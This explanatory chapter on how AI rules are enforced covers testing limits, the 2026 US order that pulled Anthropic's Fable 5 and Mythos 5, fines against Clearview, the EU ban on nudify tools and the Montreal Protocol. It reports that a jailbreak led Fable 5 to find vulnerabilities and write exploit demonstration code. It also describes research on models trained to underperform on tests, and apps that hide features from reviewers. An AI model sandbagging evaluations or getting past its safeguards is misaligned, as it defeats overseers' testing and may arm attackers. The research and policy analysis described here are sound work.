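If a model writes a working program that breaks into a computer even once, it has shown that it can. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused or held back. The evaluator may also have phrased the request badly, given the model too little time or forgotten a tool it needed. After release, many thousands of users can try approaches that a small team of evaluators never thought of.

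Even if nobody cheats, testing leaves some uncertainty. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a randomly chosen request with probability p, the chance that n random tests all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is still about 5 percent when p is 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, an evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 requests leads to a dangerous answer. For a model that receives ten million requests a day, that still allows up to about 10,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, an assumption that failed in the Volkswagen case.

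Evaluators have a partial remedy if they can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further. In December 2025 Jordan Taylor and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, described a game in which one team trained some of five models to perform below their ability in certain tests, and another team could not reliably identify which. Methods that used only requests and answers failed, and examining the models' internals was more promising but not dependable. Fine-tuning restored the suppressed ability, even with a single correct example, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform. It was therefore more useful for showing what a model could do than for proving that its earlier underperformance was deliberate.

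An authority can use this to set a more cautious rule. It can ask whether experts can bring out a dangerous ability with fine-tuning and good tools, rather than whether the model shows that ability in ordinary tests. If the experts fail after a serious effort, that is better evidence of safety but not proof, because a later technique might succeed.

### Judging results instead of reading the model

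A government can avoid some of these problems with a performance standard, a rule about results that Musser suggests as an alternative to disclosure. To enforce a limit on unfair loan refusals, for example, a regulator would need a lending model's decisions and information about the applicants, but not the model's weights or source code.

Coglianese and Nash warn that a performance standard, such as the emissions limit for diesel cars, is only as good as the test behind it. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) gives another example from New Zealand, where performance-based building regulation contributed to a crisis of leaking homes. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* compares the problem to "teaching to the test". A company can do this without fraud, for instance by training a model on questions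 very similar to the ones it expects from the regulator.

Regulators can reduce the risk that a product will recognise a test by keeping some tests secret and changing them often. But carmakers had a fair argument for publishing the emissions test, because a company should know what the law requires. A regulator could publish the limit and the general method while keeping the individual questions secret, as schools do with exams.

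Monitoring a product in use is harder to cheat than a test, because a product that treated all ordinary use as a test would have to behave well all the time. The provider of a hosted model can check samples of conversations for forbidden behaviour, and regulators can require it to report what it finds. Regulators would have to protect users' privacy and check that the provider doesn't leave out the worst cases. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model this way when people run it on their own computers. Monitoring also finds harm only after it has begun. This may be acceptable for unfair loan decisions, which an authority can correct, but not for help with a biological weapon.

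Liability makes a company pay for the damage its product causes, and a court can often order payment without understanding how the product works. Liability also gives developers a reason to look for problems that regulators would miss. But a victim may struggle to prove that a model caused the damage, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

Penalties also deter little if companies expect to escape them. If a company can gain $1 billion by cheating and sees a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $10 billion for cheating to lose money on average. The AI Act's cap of 3 percent of turnover would reach that sum only for a company with a turnover of more than $330 billion. Raising the chance of detection to 50 percent would reduce the necessary penalty to $2 billion. The road tests that caught Volkswagen cost about $69,000, so a regulator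 might deter more cheating by paying for many independent tests than by raising its maximum fine.

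## Switching off a hosted model: the US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can sometimes act against an AI model without testing it first. In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable models within hours. The department did not have to explain how the models worked or prove in court that they were dangerous.

### From launch to withdrawal in three days

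Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defending computer systems.

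Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received the letter on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time.

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it needed a licence before letting any foreigner, in any country, use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (Key, 2026, *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*).

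Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. His letter did not mention Fable 5, so the ban on it stayed in force. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The public had been without it for almost three weeks, after three days of use.

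### Why one letter was enough

Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, so their weights never leave the provider's servers. When Anthropic stopped serving them, customers had no copy to fall back on. Anthropic also sells access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but those companies are American too.

Hosting made enforcement much simpler. The letter named two models, so nobody had to define a class of dangerous AI. Any customer could check whether the models were still available. It would have been harder for the department to detect Anthropic secretly letting a foreign engineer keep using Mythos 5, but it could threaten to prosecute the company if anyone reported it.

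Nobody had to interpret the weights either, because a company can switch off a model without knowing why it behaves as it does. Secrecy even helped the government, because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself, partly because they are among its most valuable trade secrets, so it could withdraw the model completely. If Anthropic had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept running despite the letter.

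Some critics expected the order to fail because of how earlier export controls had turned out. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who noted that attempts to restrict software exports, such as the American controls on encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed. But people could copy encryption programs and pass them on, whereas Anthropic's customers could copy only the models' answers.

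Applying the order as written was harder than shutting out everyone, because it barred only foreigners and an AI provider often doesn't know who its users are. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a business may build a model into its own software, which sends requests on behalf of employees in several countries. Anthropic might see only the business's account. The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by listing approved organizations and allowing their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 too.

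### Were the government's reasons good enough?

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which people who defend computer systems do routinely. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before launch, and no tester had found a jailbreak that broadly disabled them.

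Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had the most to gain from the results. If the results are right, the order removed a product from the market, but the ability that had alarmed the government was still widely available in other models.

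The government's supporters said the danger was much greater. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused.

There were other theories about the motive. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. It also mentions the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when Anthropic tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

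On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether he had judged other companies' models by the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A company would normally expect a regulator to answer these questions before acting. A government that can act on undisclosed evidence can respond quickly to a real danger, but it can also make a mistake or punish a critic just as quickly.

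### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers information as well as goods. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

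Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these provisions against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

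It is also doubtful that typing a question into Fable 5 counts as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the department's own rules suggest it does not. Those rules require a "release" that reveals the technology, and a user sees only the model's answer, not its weights, architecture or source code. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

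The department had said in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could reply that access can give the technology away, because a rival with access can imitate a model through distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a cyber weapon. This argument seems more convincing for hacking instructions, but it would justify blocking only those instructions, not unrelated requests from foreigners, such as help with an email.

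No court has settled whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a long dispute could have put off investors. An order of doubtful legality can still work if the company needs its product back before a court can rule.

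### What Anthropic promised in return

In his final letter, seen by Reuters and quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models and to tell the government about malicious activity. The company had also agreed to work with officials on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models.

In more detailed commitments, Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards before a broad release. It would also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and compute for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

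The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. The proposed scale considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. The two sides had no such scale in June, so they could disagree about whether the same finding was minor or grave.

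These commitments are not law. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his letter of 26 June Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence terms and the list of approved organizations. The government could therefore hold Anthropic to its promises by threatening another order. Also on 26 June, Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had received no similar public order.

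### The effect on American allies

The order treated British and German users the same as Russian ones. Key writes that the disruption was small because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days, but warns that a similar order could disrupt businesses and public services that had come to rely on a model. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

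European researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

Froman points out that users outside the United States must now choose between American models that they could lose at any time and domestic or open models, many of them Chinese. If they choose open-weight models, the US government loses the power it used in June. Using this power often would probably weaken it.

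### Clearview AI and the fines it has not paid

The US government could act directly against Anthropic's managers and offices. European regulators could not do the same with Clearview AI, an American company that copied photographs of people from websites and social media into a searchable database. A customer, often a police force, uploads a picture of a stranger and receives matching photographs. Clearview runs the service itself and could switch it off as easily as Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

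In May 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million for collecting images of UK residents, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The commissioner also ordered Clearview to stop collecting their data and delete what it already held. Clearview had no office or customers in Britain and argued that British law did not apply to it.

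A tribunal agreed in October 2023 that the commissioner had no jurisdiction. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal found Clearview's activities to be within the law's territorial reach but outside the subjects it covers. The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. It sent the question of whether the fine should stand back to the lower tribunal, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) notes. In December it gave Clearview permission to appeal the jurisdiction ruling to the Court of Appeal. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) describes no further ruling as of March 2026, nearly four years after the fine.

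The data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of them. Its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unenforceable. He may be right in practice, because American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, and Clearview has no known European business that a regulator could seize or close.

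Regulators had more success with people inside their own borders. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview unlawfully. Clearview itself could be sued in American courts, and in 2022 it settled a lawsuit in Illinois by the ACLU and others, agreeing to stop offering its database to most private companies in the United States.

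Clearview is an extreme case because it could ignore Europe without losing customers there. A large AI developer that sells subscriptions to millions of Europeans has more to lose by ignoring an order from the European AI Office, even if all its servers are in America.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI quickly blocked ChatGPT there. It didn't need to check anyone's nationality, because an internet connection usually reveals a user's approximate location. Users could evade the block with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after telling users more about how it used their data, letting them object to the use of their data in training, and adding an age check.

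In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. The companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. App stores are a point of control, a part of the supply chain with so few actors that a rule applied there reaches everyone downstream. But removing the app did not cut off all access in this case. People who had already installed it could reportedly still use it, and the website remained accessible at first.

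DeepSeek had also published the weights of R1, the model that made it famous that month. Italians with enough compute could run R1 themselves without sending any data to China, which would have met much of the Garante's concern about privacy. If the Garante had wanted to stop Italians from using R1 at all, an order to DeepSeek would not have worked, even if the company had obeyed it.

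## The European ban on AI tools that undress people

The European Union's ban on "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude, applies from 2 December 2026. Anyone can visit the websites that offer these tools and see what they do, so an authority can often find a breach without examining a model's weights or learning a trade secret. But developers have published the weights of capable image models, and closing one website leaves those models available for other sites to use. Similarly, an Italian order to DeepSeek could not have affected the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

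### How the Grok scandal led to the ban

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained new picture-editing features. Users soon had it undress women and girls in photographs, and the fakes appeared on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). That would be about 190 a minute. The "sexualized" category includes more than nudes. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* says that about 22,000 of the images involved children. Elon Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. X announced restrictions in January.

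European regulators already had some powers. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how regulators opened investigations into X almost immediately under data protection law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires platforms to remove illegal content once they know about it, and the largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. But it covers fake nudes only when someone shares them on a platform, so it does little about a website that makes an image and sends it to one customer.

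Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, wanted to do more than reprimand platforms. "We should tackle the technology behind it and ban it," he said, according to Entrevue (2026). Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in May, and Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*). The vote also covered the postponement of many other duties in the AI Act, so it doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

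### Who can break the law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act. One covers realistic intimate images, videos and sound recordings of identifiable people who have not consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material.

Providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, may not offer a system intended to make such material. They also may not offer an ordinary image generator that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. A deployer, a business or other body that uses the system, breaks the law only if it uses the system to make such material, so producing it by accident is not a violation.

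The regulation bans a product and a use, but it leaves providers free to develop the technical ability to make such images. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares before the vote that "this is not a strict prohibition" (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, 2026).

The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is therefore probably more at risk from criminal law than from the AI Office. An EU directive that takes effect in 2027 will require all member states to criminalize creating such an image and then making it accessible to the public. As Seck and Maier quote it, the offence requires both steps, so it would not cover someone who made an image and kept it.

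The ban also excludes cartoons, some medical uses and partly nude images that do not reveal intimate parts. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that one of the Grok images that caused outrage showed Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. A tool that made only such images would probably remain legal under the new rule. Soares also reports a researcher's example of fake images that show Muslim women without their hijabs. The images are not sexually explicit, but some of the women may experience them as a serious violation.

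The maximum fine for a breach is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times (2026). The higher figure applies to large companies, but the AI Act uses the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A small nudify business with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000. Its owner might recover that in a few months, so an order to withdraw the product matters more than the fine.

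### When are safeguards adequate?

The regulation's examples of safeguards include removing explicit pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, looking for signs of abuse and letting people report it. A provider does not have to do all of this, but its measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If users find a way around these measures, the provider must respond.

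A company whose tool is meant for intimate images, such as those of adult performers, needs a reliable way to obtain and prove the consent of the person shown. Having the user tick a box would hardly be enough, because the user often has a reason to lie.

The regulation does not specify how much reduction is enough. Suppose people try to get a forbidden image from a popular generator 5 million times a day and its safeguards stop 99.99 percent of attempts. The generator would still produce 500 forbidden images a day. An authority would have to decide whether a competitor's safeguards work better and whether the provider could reasonably copy them. Providers had to comply before they had final guidance, because the Commission has published only draft guidelines on how the bans apply and will take comments on them until 8 January 2027.

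An authority can test whether a tool makes fake nudes of adults by giving it a picture of a person who doesn't exist. Testing whether it makes child abuse material is legally harder, because making such material is a crime even when the aim is to expose a bad product. The regulation leaves room for such tests where national law provides a defence. Outside researchers, who do much of the work of finding nudify tools, may therefore have to leave these tests to the authorities.

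### The first days

On 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps from spreading and to stop users, including children, from downloading them. It sent these requests for information under the DSA because a company that lists an app is not usually its provider. The answers could lead to an investigation and a fine, but the requests do not establish that anyone broke the law, as tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* notes.

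On the same day, nine of the ten nudify sites with the most EU visitors were still online, according to an analysis by Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, and a partner publication. *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Green politicians who had campaigned for the ban, summarizes the analysis. The ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide. The researchers uploaded a lifelike AI-generated picture of a woman or man. None of the sites refused it, eight began to undress the person without payment, and five delivered a nude for free. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, mostly with a tick box.

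No authority could have closed all ten sites within hours, so the fact that they were still online on the first day is weak evidence of what the ban will achieve. It does show that most of the operators did not withdraw voluntarily, although the regulation had been published in the Official Journal more than four months earlier. Many may believe, as Clearview apparently did, that they will never have to pay a European fine.

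With some exceptions, the AI Office enforces the ban when a system runs on a general-purpose model made by the same company or is part of a very large platform. Grok on X fits this description. National authorities handle most other systems, probably including most small nudify sites. But UA.News, citing Politico, reported that 15 months after the deadline for naming these authorities, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not done so, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. In June, Soares reported that many national authorities also lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban.

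The Commission has written to the governments concerned. If Austria continues to delay, the Commission could eventually start infringement proceedings, according to Krone's *KI-Deepfakes*. Victims can go directly to court in the meantime, but they would have to find the operator and pay for a lawyer.

### The AI Act's older bans

The lack of regulators also affects the prohibitions that have applied since February 2025. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists the banned practices, including detecting emotions at work and in schools, scoring people on unrelated personal data, collecting faces from the internet for recognition databases, and predicting crimes from personal characteristics alone. Companies also may not use AI to manipulate people or exploit the vulnerabilities of children and the elderly.

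No authority could impose the AI Act's fines for these practices during the first six months, because the rules on penalties only began to apply on 2 August 2025. Countries also had to name their regulators by that date. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no designated regulator in December 2026, 22 months after the older bans began to apply. The number of fines would therefore be a poor measure of whether companies obey, because a country without a regulator reports none however many companies break the law.

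Authorities had already used data protection law against some of the same conduct. European authorities fined Clearview for collecting faces from the internet. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, more than €600,000, over software that analysed emotions in recorded customer calls. These authorities had staff and investigative powers, which some AI regulators still lack.

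Nudify sites are easier to detect than most breaches of the older bans, because they have to attract strangers. An employer can score its workers' voices for years without anyone outside the company noticing. But once an inspector finds out, the employer is easier to punish, because it has an address, a bank account and a business to lose. The operator of a nudify site may have none of these in Europe and can reopen under another name.

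### Apps that hid their purpose from reviewers

Some nudify apps behave differently when inspected, as Volkswagen's cars did. The European non-profit AI Forensics first noticed a network of them in September 2026, and Wired published the findings in November. IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* reports that the network included more than 400 apps and websites that posed as services such as language tutors and workout coaches. One app, Viefur, appeared to be for dressing up pets in photographs.

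Under certain conditions, the apps loaded a hidden page for making sexual fakes. What a user saw could depend on the country, the language and an identifier assigned to the device. Installing the app after tapping an advertisement for the hidden feature on Facebook or Instagram appeared to be one trigger. A reviewer who downloaded the app directly from the store could have seen only the pets.

Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher, reverse-engineered the apps. He found code that contained a list of related apps and web domains, along with encryption keys and tracking codes for Facebook advertisements, so one app led him to many others. He could read this code without interpreting the image model because ordinary software hid the feature.

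In September, 27 of the apps were live on Google Play, with more than 350,000 downloads in total. Google removed most of them before Wired asked about them, and Apple removed 19 after Wired contacted it. Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the network. But at one point the operators were registering about 30 new app websites a week, so a store that removes apps one by one will fall behind.

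### Copies that nobody can recall

Copies were a problem before the current AI boom. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer withdrew DeepNude, an app that altered pictures of women to make them appear naked, within days of it becoming widely known. People who already had the program kept it, and others passed copies around.

The models have since become far better and easier to obtain. In 2022 developers released Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with open weights. In 2024 the company Runway removed version 1.5 from its page on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, but other users put the same file back on the site. By late 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million models, many of them altered versions of others.

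Most open-weight models have nothing to do with sexual images, but many people have adapted some to make them. In 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict particular people. Users had downloaded these variants, 96 percent of which targeted women, nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Not every download led to a fake nude, but no authority can withdraw the downloaded copies.

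The research organization Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight general-purpose models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate did not cover image generators. Any such gap matters less for this ban than for one on advanced hacking tools, because an image model from several years ago can make a convincing fake. Even if every developer stopped publishing weights, people could still make these fakes with the existing files.

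The regulation accounts for this limit by requiring only corrections that are reasonable given how a provider distributes its system, and it mentions open-source releases. Unlike Anthropic with Fable 5, a developer that has published its weights cannot correct the model for everyone who uses it. It can only improve the next version and take down its own copy. The ban can still require new models to have safeguards at release, and a business that alters a model and sells the result as a nudify app becomes liable for that app.

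These measures can hardly reach someone who runs an altered model at home, because no website records the request and no bank handles a payment. The police may learn of the image only if the person shares it or a victim finds it.

### Pressure on the companies in between

Many people who use these websites and apps would probably not run a model at home instead, because that takes some technical skill and a suitable computer rather than just a photograph and a few clicks. The websites and apps depend on much larger companies. All ten sites in the Agora analysis used Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attacks. Eight accepted a Google login, and at least five took payments through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut.

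App stores can remove an app at once, but their record so far is mixed. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found more than 100 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Apple said it had removed 28 of them and Google removed 31, according to the group's *Broken Promises*. In April the group's *Dangerous by Design* reported that the stores' search functions still pointed users to such apps, and Apple removed another 15. Both times the companies acted on a list that outsiders had compiled, although they had reviewed the apps themselves before release.

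Search engines could also make the sites harder to find. Internet Matters, a British organization for children's online safety, tried several search terms on Google, Bing and Yahoo and found 21 nudify sites on the first pages of results. The term "nudify AI" led only to articles about the problem, perhaps because of heavy press coverage rather than a decision by the search companies. Still, this shows that a search page can be useful without linking to the tools.

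The operators find new customers through advertising. Indicator, a publication on digital deception that worked with Agora on its analysis, counted at least 11,336 advertisements for nudify websites on Meta's platforms between February and the summer of 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7 percent of them, but an advertisement that runs for several days before its removal has already reached many potential customers. The EU requires Meta to show who paid for an advertisement, but *Meta's Unsuccessful Crackdown*, from the American Sunlight Project, found that advertisers could enter names such as "AB" or "111". Meta showed accurate business names for the same apps in Singapore and Taiwan, so it could probably do so in Europe.

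It is uncertain how much these measures would reduce use. Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports that Chad Steel, a researcher who led a survey of teenagers, expects limited effects because many teenagers already know how to reach the tools through websites or messaging apps. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), 52.4 percent of traffic to nudify sites came directly, 25 percent from search engines and only 2.7 percent from advertisements. These shares probably understate the effect of advertisements, because someone who clicks on one advertisement and later returns ten times by typing in the address counts once as advertising traffic and ten times as direct traffic.

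Payment companies could hurt the operators more, since a site that can't collect money has little reason to keep running. In August 2025 American state attorneys general asked Apple Pay and Google Pay to stop processing payments for such services, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Sites can switch to cryptocurrency, but they would lose customers who don't have any. Losing a technical service can do even more damage. In May 2025 MrDeepfakes, then the best-known website for pornographic deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off, and its operators said they had lost data and would not return.

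European law gives regulators more power over some of these companies than others. The DSA applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, and the Commission can fine the largest ones. The DSA was not written for card companies, and the AI Act's ban applies to those who provide or use the tools. Green politicians want Visa and Mastercard held responsible for their role, but regulators would probably have to rely on other laws or on the companies' own rules.

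### What would show that the practice has become rarer?

The ban cannot eliminate fake nudes while people run altered models on private computers, but it may make them rarer and more expensive. Philipp Hacker, a professor of law at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make such images harder to create and use. Many people who make such an image on impulse might give up if they had to pay more, search longer or learn to run a model themselves.

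Counting the sites that close would not show whether the ban works. Indicator reviewed 85 nudify sites before the ban and found that some had shut down but that the business as a whole had adapted. Visits can also shift between sites, so traffic to one site is a poor guide to the whole market. Indicator reported that Clothoff, one of the best-known sites, had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its earlier monthly average, while combined traffic to ten leading sites rose only 4 percent in six months. If a regulator had closed only Clothoff, its customers might have gone to other sites.

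A better measure is the number of European visits to a large group of sites, compared with visits from elsewhere. The ten sites in the Agora analysis had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and about 32 million from the rest of the world. If the European figure fell to 3 million within a year while the figure for the rest of the world stayed the same, the ban would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to add new sites to the group as old ones closed and allow for Europeans who use VPNs.

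Prices and free samples would provide further evidence. Five of the ten sites gave the researchers a free nude, so repeating the test could show whether a first image had become harder to get. Rising prices would suggest higher costs for the operators, especially if they also had to replace their payment companies and web addresses more often.

None of these figures includes images made at home or through private chats. Surveys of victims can cover those, because people can report the harm whatever tool was used. In a Save the Children survey in Spain before the ban, one in five young people said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude while they were minors. Repeating the survey with teenagers who grow up under the ban would help show whether fewer of them become victims, although some victims never learn that such an image exists.

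## The Montreal Protocol: banning a chemical that was in every refrigerator

Nudify tools are hard to suppress partly because the models behind them are already on so many computers. In the 1980s, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were similarly widespread. They were in refrigerators all over the world, as well as in air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and manufacturers used them to clean electronic parts. CFCs were cheap, legal and safe to handle. But the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

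Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. The world produced roughly 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs in 1986, weighted by how much ozone each type destroys. By 2004 reported production was below 100,000 tonnes, and by 2010 it had almost stopped, apart from some permitted uses. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

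### Limits on factories and imports

The protocol did not require anyone to give up a refrigerator. It limited how much each country could produce and consume. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, uses a simple definition of consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that made 10,000 tonnes of CFCs, imported 2,000 and exported 5,000 would have consumed 7,000 tonnes. Its officials needed records from factories and traders but did not need to know who owned which appliance. There were also few enough factories to monitor. In 1986 only 22 of the treaty's members produced CFCs, and the larger plants in developed countries made about 95 percent of the world's output, as Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015) report in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*.

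The first deadlines were modest. Developed countries had to freeze their consumption of CFCs in 1989 and halve it by 1998. As the evidence of damage grew and substitutes appeared, governments tightened the schedule, and developed countries had to end their consumption by the start of 1996. Developing countries with low consumption per person got more time. They had to freeze their consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010. A mechanic could still refill an old refrigerator with recycled CFCs, but the supply shrank every year.

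### Trade bans against countries outside the treaty

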